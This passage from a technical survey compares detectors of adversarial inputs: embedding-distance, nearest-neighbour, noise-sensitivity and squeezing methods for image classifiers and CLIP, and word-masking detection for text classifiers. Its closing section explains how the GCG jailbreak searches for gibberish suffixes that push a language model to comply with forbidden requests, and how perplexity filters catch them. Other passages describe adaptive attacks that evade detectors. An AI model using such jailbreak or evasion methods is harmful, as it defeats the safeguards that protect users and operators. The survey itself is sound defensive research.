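*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* shows how much the weights can matter. It compares a version of the Mahalanobis detector tuned separately for each attack with one it calls attack-agnostic. The two have identical scores against FGSM on all four classifiers, which suggests that the researchers tuned the second version's weights on FGSM and reused them for the other attacks. On ResNet34, an image classifier, the second version lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.131 against PGD and from 0.710 to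 0.386 against Carlini-Wagner. Against PGD, the detector therefore usually rated clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer classifier, the second version did slightly better against PGD than the first, with an AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.973.

### Neighbours and local dimension

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) compares an input with individual training images instead of fitting a shape to each class. At every layer, it finds the k training images whose embeddings are closest to the input's. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog, these neighbours may be mostly cats in the early layers and mostly dogs in the later ones. Across all layers, the method counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the network's answer, then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set of clean images. If 3 of 100 calibration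 images have a count at least as high, the input's p-value is about 0.03. Flagging inputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less flags about 5% of clean images, provided that new clean images resemble the calibration set. The method needs no attack examples to compute the counts or set the threshold.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues applied to adversarial examples in 2018, looks at how the distances to the neighbours are spread. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a plane it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. In a high-dimensional region, most of the neighbours therefore lie near the outer edge. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, from nearest to farthest, the estimate is

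LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4 give about 15. Ma and colleagues found that attacked images tend to have higher estimates, which is expected if the attack pushes an embedding off a thin surface into the space around it. They too computed the estimate at several layers and combined the results with a regression trained on clean and attacked images, so Rojas counts the statistic as unsupervised but not the whole method. Of these four early methods, only deep k-nearest neighbours was unsupervised as originally used.

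### Tighter clusters with U-CAN

These methods use the classifier's embeddings unchanged, and training shaped those embeddings for classification. U-CAN, by Mizrahi and colleagues, reshapes them for detection. It leaves the classifier frozen and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several layers. Each auxiliary network compresses its layer's embedding into a shorter vector and scales it to length 1, which places it on the surface of a sphere. The network also learns a centre on the sphere for each class.

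The training method, ArcFace, comes from face recognition. It measures the angle θ between an image's vector and the centre of its class, then calculates the error as if the angle were θ + m, where m is a fixed margin. To reduce this larger error, the auxiliary network has to pull the clean images of each class into a tight cluster, which should make a small displacement easier to see. Training uses only labelled clean images. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the layers without attacks, by measuring how well each one separated the classes of clean validation images.

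U-CAN only supplies the vectors, and an existing detector has to score them. Mizrahi and colleagues tried deep k-nearest neighbours and deep neural rejection (DNR), which rejects inputs whose embeddings at different layers do not fit together. They tested three classifiers on CIFAR-10, photographs of 45 kinds of mammal, and six classes from ImageNet. These are the average F1 scores for attacks with a budget of 8/255:

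| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| The same with U-CAN | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| DNR | 68.9 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| The same with U-CAN | 79.7 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

U-CAN improves both detectors on average, but not in every test. With the VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10, it lowered the score of deep k-nearest neighbours against AutoAttack from 72.4 to 69.4, barely above the 66.7 that a detector would get by flagging every input.

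The paper plots the detection rate against the share of flags that are correct, but only as averages over many tests. For each test it gives just the F1 score, and different combinations of detection rate and false-positive rate can produce the same score. When half the test images are attacked, F1 = 2d / (1 + d + f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. A detector could score 83.6% by catching 72% of attacks with no false alarms, or by catching every attack and flagging 39% of clean images. The scores are also best cases, because Mizrahi and colleagues used the attacks to choose the thresholds.

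Surprisingly, FGSM was the hardest attack to detect, although it is the crudest and adds a lot of grain to the pixels. This is possibly because it often fails. In Rojas's tests at the same budget, a CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 47% of FGSM images correctly, but fewer than 1% of PGD images. An attacked image of a cat that the network still classifies as a cat may have an ordinary cat embedding. If the test counted such images as attacks, it would have penalised the detector for missing them.

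### Students that cannot follow the teacher

Rojas's own detector looks at the relation between an image and its embedding. He adapted it from a method for finding defective products in factories. A ResNet-18 classifier, which is also the target of the attack, serves as the teacher. Ten small student networks learn to reproduce the teacher's features from patches of clean images. On new clean images they come close. An attack shifts the teacher's features in ways that the students have never learned to follow, so their predictions should be wrong and should also differ from one another. With t(x) for the teacher's features, sᵢ(x) for those of student i and s̄(x) for the students' average, the two quantities are

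e(x) = mean of ‖sᵢ(x) − t(x)‖² and v(x) = mean of ‖sᵢ(x) − s̄(x)‖².

The detector rescales each one by its mean and standard deviation on clean images and adds the results. Rojas gave the students a different architecture from the teacher's because students too similar to the teacher might reproduce its features even on attacked images.

The students train on clean images, but Rojas chose which version to keep by testing on images attacked with FGSM. He considers this step useful but unnecessary, though his results include it.

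He tested FGSM and PGD with a range of budgets and measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%, which would be 10% for random guessing. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the averages are:

| Average detection rate | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
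|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student-teacher | 100% | 92% | 44% | 12% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| LID | 68% | 34% | 35% | 27% |

The Mahalanobis and LID detectors had an advantage because their layer weights were fitted on FGSM images. Even allowing for that, the student-teacher detector did very poorly on ImageNet, where it needed a perturbation budget of 64/255 to reach 89%. Rojas suggests that this is because the photographs are so varied. His student networks must learn the whole function that turns images into features, while the other two methods only need to describe the features. He also had little computing power to train larger student networks.

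The perfect score on MNIST came almost entirely from detecting attacks that failed. At that budget, the classifier still labeled 99.1% of the attacked digits correctly. On ImageNet, the same attack succeeded on every image, and the detector did little better than chance. The detector seems to respond more to the alteration of the image than to the error it causes, so a slightly dirty scan of a digit might well trigger it too.

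### Sparse features in vision-language models

Besides fooling classifiers, adversarial inputs can make vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, describe something that is not in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for attacks on these models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the embedding from them. In SAEgis the dictionary has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once. The researchers trained autoencoders at several points inside the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 500,000 samples and no attacks.

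The researchers first tried reconstruction error as an unsupervised score, since an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might reconstruct unusual embeddings badly. The error differed negligibly between clean and attacked images, so they used attacks to find out which features matter. They compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones, picked the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack, and scored each new image by how many of these were active. Only the threshold comes from clean data alone. It is the score that 2% of the 100 calibration images exceed, so it depends on two or three images.

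The tests covered SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which create the altered image on other models and rely on its transferring to the target. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The paper reports detection rates and precision, the share of flags that are correct, and the false-positive rate follows from these. For a version of SAEgis that combines three layers, the results against M-Attack depended heavily on where the features and threshold came from:

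| Features and threshold from | Tested on | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 100% | 1% |
| Photographs | Medical images | 90% | 1% |
| Medical images | Medical images | 91% | 5% |
| Medical images | Photographs | 100% | 19% |

The photographs come from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. In the last of these tests, the false-positive rate against FOA-Attack was 22%, eleven times the target. A simpler detector compared ordinary embeddings from the same layers with the averages for clean and attacked images. It did far worse, flagging about 77% of the clean photographs when its averages came from medical images.

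SAEgis transferred better between attacks than between kinds of image. With features chosen using SSA-CWA, the three-layer version caught 90% to 99% of M-Attack images, depending on the dataset. A detector at the first block of the vision encoder caught 83% to 98% on its own, while one at the layer that passes visual information to the language model caught only 30% to 58%. The SAEgis paper suggests that different attacks disturb fine texture in similar ways but shift the overall meaning of the embedding differently. If so, features chosen using one attack are least useful against another in the late layers, even though an attack's effect may be largest there.

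### Comparing images with descriptions of noise

A detector can also use the embeddings of a separate model, without using the target model. A4D, from *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2026), computes the cosine similarity between an image's CLIP embedding and the embedding of each of ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It uses 200 clean images to learn the mean and standard deviation of each similarity, and the direction in which the standardised similarities vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction.

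This is an odd choice for an anomaly detector, because a small shift should be easiest to detect along directions where clean images vary least. It can work if attacks push images far along an axis that already runs from smooth images to noisy ones. A naturally grainy photograph would then probably also score high.

The researchers tested seven attacks on four classifiers, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for the attacks that take a fixed limit, and reported only AUROC. On three of the classifiers, A4D scored at least 0.947 against FGSM, PGD, BIM and AutoAttack, but only 0.77 to 0.86 against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and on the fourth, ConvNeXt-Tiny, it scored about 0.63 against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The researchers found that perturbations from these two attacks tend to follow the edges in the image, so they look less like noise.

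For the noisier attacks, CLIP may not add much. On one classifier, a simple estimate of pixel noise had an AUROC of 0.996 against FGSM, the same as A4D, and 0.977 against AutoAttack, compared with 0.998 for A4D. A4D had a larger advantage over the noise estimate against Carlini-Wagner (0.78 vs. 0.50) and Square (0.94 vs. 0.70).

A4D learns its parameters from clean images, but the researchers used attacked images to design it. They chose the phrases by hand according to how well they worked on validation data. The plainest candidate, "A noisy image", hardly separated clean images from attacked ones, which they could only have learned by testing it on attacked images. They also used a validation set that included attacks to choose how to combine the similarities. The winning method's seven scores on that set are identical to those in the main results for the same classifier, so the final test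 for that classifier was probably not independent. The effect is probably small, since the runner-up scored only about one point lower on average.

### Hundreds of dimensions at once

All these detectors face the same objection, that how unusual an input is doesn't determine whether it is wrong. The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose clean embeddings have 512 coordinates that independently follow bell curves. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a clean image then averages 512, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32, and a threshold of about 566 flags 5% of clean images.

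Suppose an attack shifts the embedding by five standard deviations in one direction. In the earlier example with two coordinates, a point that far out was an obvious outlier. Here the shift adds 25 to an average squared distance of 512, which is less than the ordinary variation between clean images, so the detector catches only about one such attack in five. If a new camera instead moves every coordinate of harmless images 10% further from its average, their squared distance rises by 21%, to about 620, and the detector flags around nine in ten of them.

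If the attack's direction were known in advance, a detector could catch nearly all of the shifted embeddings by measuring only that direction. Attack examples provide this knowledge, which may be why SAEgis succeeded with selected features where the reconstruction error, which covers the whole embedding, had failed.

Mahalanobis distance can also miss adversarial inputs whose embeddings lie near the centre of a class. An embedding exactly at the class average has a distance of zero, which counts as the most normal score possible, yet in 512 dimensions almost no clean image lies anywhere near the average. The A4D paper found a similar structure in CLIP, where the embeddings of clean images lie in a thin shell around their average, with very few close to the middle. A detector could flag distances that are too small as well as those that are too large, but under the usual score only large distances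 count as suspicious.

A larger shift of twenty standard deviations in a single direction would add 400 to the squared distance, and the detector would catch almost every such attack. Mahalanobis detectors do catch many PGD images, so some attacks probably move embeddings about that far along directions in which clean images hardly vary. An attacker using PGD has no reason to avoid those directions unless they know that a detector is measuring them.

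## Do adversarial images react differently to small changes?

A detector can alter an image slightly and compare the network's responses before and after. Each image then serves as its own reference, whereas an embedding's distance from the nearest class has to be compared with the distances of other images, which vary a great deal even when the images are clean. Nie and colleagues altered images with a blur. Other detectors simplify the image or add random noise, and for text they swap words or characters. A harmless change should barely affect the network's response to a clean image. It may affect the response to an attacked image more, because the attack depends on exact pixel values, but some changes affect attacked images less than clean ones.

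### Simplifying the image

Feature squeezing is an early version of this idea. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that an image can take far more possible values than a network needs to recognise it, which gives attackers room to work in. They removed some of that room in three ways. One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels in each colour, another replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and the last averages similar patches from a wider area. The anomaly score is

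s(x) = ‖p(x) − p(q(x))‖₁,

where q(x) is the simplified image, p lists the class probabilities, and the bars add up the absolute differences. The score is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 2 if the network is certain of one class before and of another after.

Suppose a model gives a clean photograph probabilities of 90% for cat, 8% for dog and 2% for truck, and 86%, 11% and 3% after squeezing. The score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. An attacked copy might get 5%, 93% and 2% before squeezing and 80%, 18% and 2% afterward, because squeezing removes much of the perturbation. Its score is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5.

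Squeezing must leave clean images recognisable to the network. On MNIST, reducing the digits to pure black and white lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.3%. Nearly all clean digits scored below 0.0005, and this squeezer alone caught 90% of successful attacks. The same reduction removes too much detail from colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, it changed the network's prediction for so many clean images that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, and the detector caught only about 1% of attacks.

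An operator doesn't know which squeezer suits the next attack, so Xu and colleagues ran several and kept the highest score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for fitting exceeded it. These are the detection rates of the best combination for each dataset, counting only attacks that fooled the network:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
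| BIM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | – | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 100% | 100% | 92–100% |
| All attacks tried | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

On photographs, this nearly reverses the ranking for frequency detectors, which found FGSM easily and often missed Carlini-Wagner. The size of the perturbation is again the likely reason, since a little smoothing undoes the tiny changes from Carlini-Wagner but not the coarser ones from FGSM. The two signals could therefore complement each other. But Carlini-Wagner has a margin setting that moves the image further past the class boundary with a larger perturbation, and squeezing would probably undo fewer of those attacks.

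Feature squeezing also mainly detects successful attacks. On MNIST, it flagged 98% of them but only 20% of failed ones, whereas Rojas's student-teacher detector caught failed attacks too. Feature squeezing is more useful for preventing errors, but an operator who wants early warning that someone is probing the system might prefer a detector that also flags failed attacks.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, but they tried many squeezers and reported the combination that caught the most attacks, so attack examples influenced the design. The false-positive rate on ImageNet was 8.3%, above the 5% target. Chance could account for part of the gap, since only about 450 clean images were used to set the threshold and as many to test it.

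### Noise and the gap between two classes

Feature squeezing measures how much the class probabilities change, regardless of which class becomes more likely. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added random noise to the image and looked for a shift towards the class it belonged to before the attack.

Roth and colleagues had a geometric reason to expect this shift. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attacked image's distance from its original was only about 7.5% of its distance from the nearest other image. Random steps away from the attacked image should therefore favour the original class over any other. When they mapped the network's predictions around attacked images, they found each one in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class. Noise alone usually didn't restore the right answer, because it raised the probability of the original class but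 on average not enough to make it the highest. They therefore tested for the rise in probability rather than a change in the predicted class.

Let y be the class that the network predicts, z a rival class, and f_y and f_z their logits. The gap between them is

f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x).

It is negative as long as y is ahead. It is also called the log-odds, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Adding noise η changes the gap by

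g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x).

The same change can mean different things for different pairs of classes. Noise may push clean dog images towards cat quite often and towards truck hardly ever. For every pair, Roth and colleagues therefore computed the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation σ_{y,z} of this change over clean training images of class y and many samples of noise. The anomaly score for an input is

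ḡ_{y,z}(x) = (average of g_{y,z}(x, η) over the noise − μ_{y,z}) / σ_{y,z}.

The detector flags the input if the score for any rival z reaches the threshold for that pair.

For example, suppose a network predicts dog for an image, with logits of 8 for dog and 6 for cat. The gap, cat minus dog, is 6 − 8 = −2. With noise added, the logits average 5 and 7, so the gap becomes +2, a change of +4. If the same noise changes the gap for clean dog images by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the score is (4 − 0.5)/1 = 3.5. A threshold of 3 would flag the image. The image could get the same score without the noise reversing the prediction. If the logits went from 12 and 6 to 9 and 7, the gap would also change by +4, but dog would still be ahead.

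Roth and colleagues tested the detector on PGD with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, about the smallest at which nearly every attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.1% of attacks on their best network with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and 94% to 95% on two smaller networks with false-positive rates of about 1%. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. These are the best figures for any detector described so far, but the method failed when independent researchers designed attacks against it. Even before that, Roth and colleagues had tested it against an attacker that averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. On the best CIFAR-10 network, it then caught only 71.4% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

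The rival class with the highest score is also a good guess at the original class, so the test can help correct an answer as well as reject it. Adding a small classifier that Roth and colleagues trained on attacked images raised the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7%.

The detector's means and standard deviations come from clean images, but Roth and colleagues used attack examples to set its thresholds. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a held-out set of clean and attacked images while keeping the false-positive rate below 1%. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, each with its own threshold, and many combinations of thresholds give the same false-positive rate, so attack examples are needed to tell which combination catches the most attacks. An operator without any could set every pair's threshold to the same false-positive rate, but would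 probably catch somewhat fewer attacks.

### Images that resist noise but not an attack

An attacker can pass a noise test by pushing the image further into the wrong class, where noise no longer returns it to the correct one. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds a second test to catch images that have been pushed too far.

One detection method relies on two properties of natural images that seem to conflict: random noise rarely changes how a network classifies them, but a deliberate attack easily does. Both can be true because images have so many dimensions. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a total distance of about 39, but only about 0.1 in any one direction chosen beforehand. If a roughly flat class boundary lies 0.5 away, an attack can reach it by moving the image 0.5 straight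 towards it, while noise that moves the image nearly 80 times as far almost never crosses it.

The first test measures how much the class probabilities change under noise,

Δ(x) = ‖p(x) − p(x + η)‖₁,

and flags the image if Δ is large. The second test attacks the image with PGD and counts the steps needed to change the network's answer. It flags the image if this takes too many steps, so being unusually hard to attack counts as suspicious. An attacked image that has barely crossed the boundary should fail the first test because noise sends it back. One that has gone deep into the wrong class passes the first test but should fail the second.

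Roth and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest class boundary was 0.27 for clean images and 0.37 for PGD images. This is evidence against Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples respond to noise because they sit near a boundary. PGD can keep moving an image after it has crossed the boundary. Direction seems to matter more than distance, since random steps from an attacked image tend to lead towards its original class.

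Yu and colleagues ran their main tests on ImageNet. Against attackers who knew the network but not the detector, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the detector caught 97.6% of PGD attacks and 98.1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and a budget of 0.1, large enough to distort many images visibly. The attack now tried to fool the network and pass both tests at once. These are the detection rates for the PGD version at a false-positive rate of 20%, with different learning rates, which control the size of the attack's steps:

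| Learning rate | Noise test alone | Step-counting test alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Attacks that passed one test tended to fail the other, as Yu and colleagues had predicted. The combined detector sometimes does worse than the better single test because each of its tests needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false-positive rate at 20%. It also includes a version of the step-counting test meant for attacks that don't aim at a particular class, and that version caught almost none of these attacks. The combined detector's lowest detection rate was 49%, which fell to 26.4% when the false-positive rate was lowered to 10%. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of attacks designed to evade it, even with a false-positive rate of 20%.

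Yu and colleagues recommend the detector only for networks where both properties hold, and they found that neither did on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and clean images lay relatively far from the boundaries because small images have fewer dimensions. The detector is also slow, taking about five seconds for a clean ImageNet photograph, mostly spent on attacking the image.

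### Weak noise and strong noise

Experiments on CLIP at first seem to contradict the idea that attacked images are sensitive to noise. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured the feature drift of an image's embedding h(x) relative to the embedding's length:

τ(x) = ‖h(x + η) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.

Images attacked with PGD drifted less than clean ones under noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel. Xing and colleagues call this false stability and note that earlier work on other networks found the opposite. Their detector therefore flags an image when its drift is too small. They chose the threshold of 0.2 from clean images alone.

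Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, repeated the measurement over a much wider range of noise, using the plain distance without dividing by the embedding's length. Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones, as Xing and colleagues had found, but under stronger noise they drifted much more. This reversal appeared with uniform and Gaussian noise, for attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and on ImageNet as well as eight more specialised datasets. Strong changes to colour and geometry also moved attacked images further than clean ones.

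The two findings about CLIP are therefore compatible, and noise strength also helps explain the results from other networks. The ImageNet network that Yu and colleagues tested tolerated Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, close to the 0.12 that Malik and colleagues used as strong noise. The log-odds test also differs in that it measures the direction of the change. An attacked image could drift less in total than a clean one and still move further towards its original class.

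To explain the reversal, Malik and colleagues suggest that clean images occupy a broad region of CLIP's embedding space, where nearby points have similar content, and that an attack moves an image into a small pocket outside that region. Weak noise can't push the embedding out of the pocket, so the embedding hardly moves. Strong noise pushes it out and back towards the clean region, so it moves further than the embedding of a clean image, which stays within that region. In support, they found that stronger noise brought the embeddings of attacked images steadily closer to those of clean images with noise added.

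That evidence fits a simpler explanation of the strong-noise result. If strong noise overwhelms the perturbation, the embeddings of a clean image and its attacked copy should end up in about the same place, and the attacked copy drifts further because it started further away. Suppose the clean embedding is at (0, 0), the attacked one is at (10, 0), and strong noise moves both to (−3, 4). The clean image has then drifted 5 and the attacked one about 13.6. This explanation doesn't require a pocket, but it doesn't explain why attacked images drift less under weak noise.

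The gap almost disappears in models that have had adversarial training, which is training on attacked images to make a model harder to fool. Malik and colleagues tested two such versions of CLIP, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, and clean and attacked images drifted by nearly the same amount at every noise strength. They take this as support for the pockets, which they think adversarial training removes. It also fits the simpler account, because if an attack can't move an embedding far, both images start from nearly the same place. Either way, drift does little to protect these models, even though attacks on them often succeed. On the eight specialised datasets, FARE classified only 25.9% of attacked images correctly and DeltaCLIP-L 49.9%.

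### Defending only the flagged images

A system doesn't have to reject the images it flags. It can apply a defence to them that would do too much damage if it were applied to every image. Xing and colleagues respond to a suspicious image with a counterattack. They use PGD to find a small change δ that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is,

maximise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 4/255.

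This doesn't require knowing the correct class. It helps an attacked image because moving it almost anywhere else is an improvement, but a clean image is usually better left unchanged.

Malik and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which images to counterattack, one based on weak noise and the other on strong noise. They used a large CLIP model and PGD with a budget of 4/255. The accuracies are averages over the eight datasets, and the last column is the mean of the two before it:

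| Images counterattacked | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% | 38.1% |
| All | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Those that drift too little under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Those that drift too much under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The strong-noise rule raised the mean from 65.7% to 71.4%, entirely because it did less damage to clean images. It flagged about 9.7% of them, compared with more than 25% under the weak-noise rule. Malik and colleagues don't give a detection rate, but the table allows a rough estimate. Almost every attacked image is misclassified without a defence, so accuracy falls whenever a rule misses an image that the counterattack could have repaired. Both rules lowered the 70.9% accuracy by only a little more than one point, so they missed about 2% of the repairable attacks. It is unknown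 how many of the other attacks they flagged.

The false-positive rate probably varies widely between kinds of image. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues added the counterattack, with the strong-noise rule, to a defence called R-TPT. Accuracy on clean satellite images fell by 11.2 points, from 55.0% to 43.7%, while no other dataset lost more than 1.1 points. Since the system counterattacks only flagged images, the rule must have flagged at least about 11% of the clean satellite images, and possibly far more. An operator working with satellite images would need to measure the rate on them rather than rely on the average.

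The strong-noise rule also improved a defence that shifts an image's embedding towards the average embedding of ten noisy copies. This defence had a mean accuracy of at most 65.1% when applied to every image, but reached 72.8% when applied only to flagged images. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 68.4% to 73.2% for this type of defence, but in the detailed results those figures are for prompt tuning, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image and averages the predictions for several altered copies. That improvement came from adding the counterattack for flagged images.

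Malik and colleagues used attacked images to tune their method, which they call training-free. They tried a range of noise strengths and thresholds and kept those with the highest mean accuracy on clean and attacked images, on the same eight datasets as the main results. The 9.7% false-positive rate was a by-product of that choice. An operator with only clean images could instead set the threshold to flag 5% of them, but the published results don't show how many attacks the method would then miss.

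*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses drift to decide both whether and how strongly to correct an image. The researchers found that existing defences deteriorate sharply as attacks get stronger, because the strength of the correction is typically fixed. They measure the relative increase in drift from weak to strong noise, which reflects both that attacked images drift less than clean ones under weak noise and that they drift more under strong noise. In an invented example, a clean image's drift might triple from 0.20 to 0.60, while an attacked image's rises sevenfold from 0.15 to 1.05. The ratio also allows for images that are unusually sensitive to all noise. A clean image that drifts from 0.35 to 1.05 has the same strong-noise drift as the attacked one, but its drift has only tripled.

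Malik and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the drift rule. They created every attack against CLIP without the defence, and argue that this is realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know which defence a particular system uses. *FPT-Noise* (2025), another defence for CLIP, makes the same assumption in its main tests. An attacker who knew the rule could also design the attack to keep drift low under strong noise. Yu and colleagues used a similar approach to reduce the detection rate of their own noise test to 6.6%. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's embeddings directly, tests adaptive attacks and reports that some robustness remains.

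## Do the signals carry over to text and to prompts for language models?

A detector for images can add noise too faint to change what a picture shows. Text allows no such change, because the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Removing the word "a" from a sentence usually does no harm, but removing "not" can reverse its meaning. A stability test for text therefore has to mask, swap or paraphrase words, with no guarantee that the meaning survives. The spectral signal has no direct counterpart, since text has no brightness to divide into frequencies. The closest substitute is a measure of how improbable the words are under a language model. Embeddings carry over most easily, because a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an embedding for each token at every layer.

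### Word swaps in text classifiers

Word-swap attacks on text classifiers are the closest relatives of adversarial images. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for the swapped words by hiding one word at a time. For a text T, their detector first computes e(T), the average of the token embeddings in the classifier's last layer. It ranks the words by how strongly the classifier's error responds to each one, takes the top 20, and replaces each in turn with a mask token, which stands for a missing word. The sensitivity of word k is

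s_k = 1 − cos(e(T), e(T_k)),

where T_k is the text with word k masked. The sensitivity is 0 if masking the word leaves the direction of the embedding unchanged, and it grows as the two embeddings diverge.

Tuck and Verma tested two classifiers on film reviews, business reviews and news items, using three attacks. Average sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. The ratio was similar whether they masked 20 random words (1.88) or the most important ones (1.93). An attack may therefore make the whole text less stable, not just the swapped words, although 20 random words from a short news item will include many of the swapped ones.

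Twice the average sensitivity is not enough for a good detector if clean texts vary widely. They probably do, because masking one word changes the average more in a ten-word text than in a two-hundred-word text, so short clean texts should have higher scores. Tuck and Verma use a trained classifier rather than a simple threshold on the sensitivity. They feed the sensitivities and importance scores, in word order, to a BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence in both directions. They trained it on 5,000 texts per test, half of them attacked, so GPS is a supervised detector, although the paper presents it as an answer to the lack of attack-agnostic detection.

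Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier, its accuracy was:

| Attack | What the attack changes | Most important words masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters, as in typing errors | 93% | 83% |
| TextFooler | Words, replaced with near-synonyms | 89% | 78% |
| BERT-Attack | Words, replaced with ones that a language model finds likely in context | 83% | 71% |

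The average with the most important words is 88.5%, consistent with the abstract's claim of over 85%, but five of the 18 individual results are below 85%. The lowest is 75.5%, for BERT-Attack on film reviews. Replacements that fit their sentence more naturally are harder to detect.

The last column is the better measure of what stability contributes on its own. When the detector masks random words, they all get the same importance score, so the BiLSTM's only useful inputs are the sensitivities and their positions. Some of the 11 points it gains from ranking the words may come from the importance scores, which do not measure stability.

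GPS usually kept most of its accuracy when Tuck and Verma trained it on one attack and tested it on another. Its F1 score fell from 90 to 84 between TextFooler and BERT-Attack and rose slightly between TextFooler and DeepWordBug. But a detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings scored only 65 against BERT-Attack, no better than it would have scored by flagging every text in a set where half were attacked. An operator who has only crude attacks to train on would have the same problem detecting more fluent ones.

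### Perplexity and the suffixes of 2023

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a jailbreak attack called GCG, which was an easier target for detectors. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. A computer search keeps replacing these tokens with others that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search doesn't favour readable text, so the suffixes look like gibberish.

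Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text of n tokens the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000.

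A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which an operator can set using only ordinary prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas proposed such a filter in 2023 and found that nearly 90% of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Harmless prompts, such as code or text in other languages, can also have high perplexity, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that also considers prompt length. Training that classifier requires examples of attacks.

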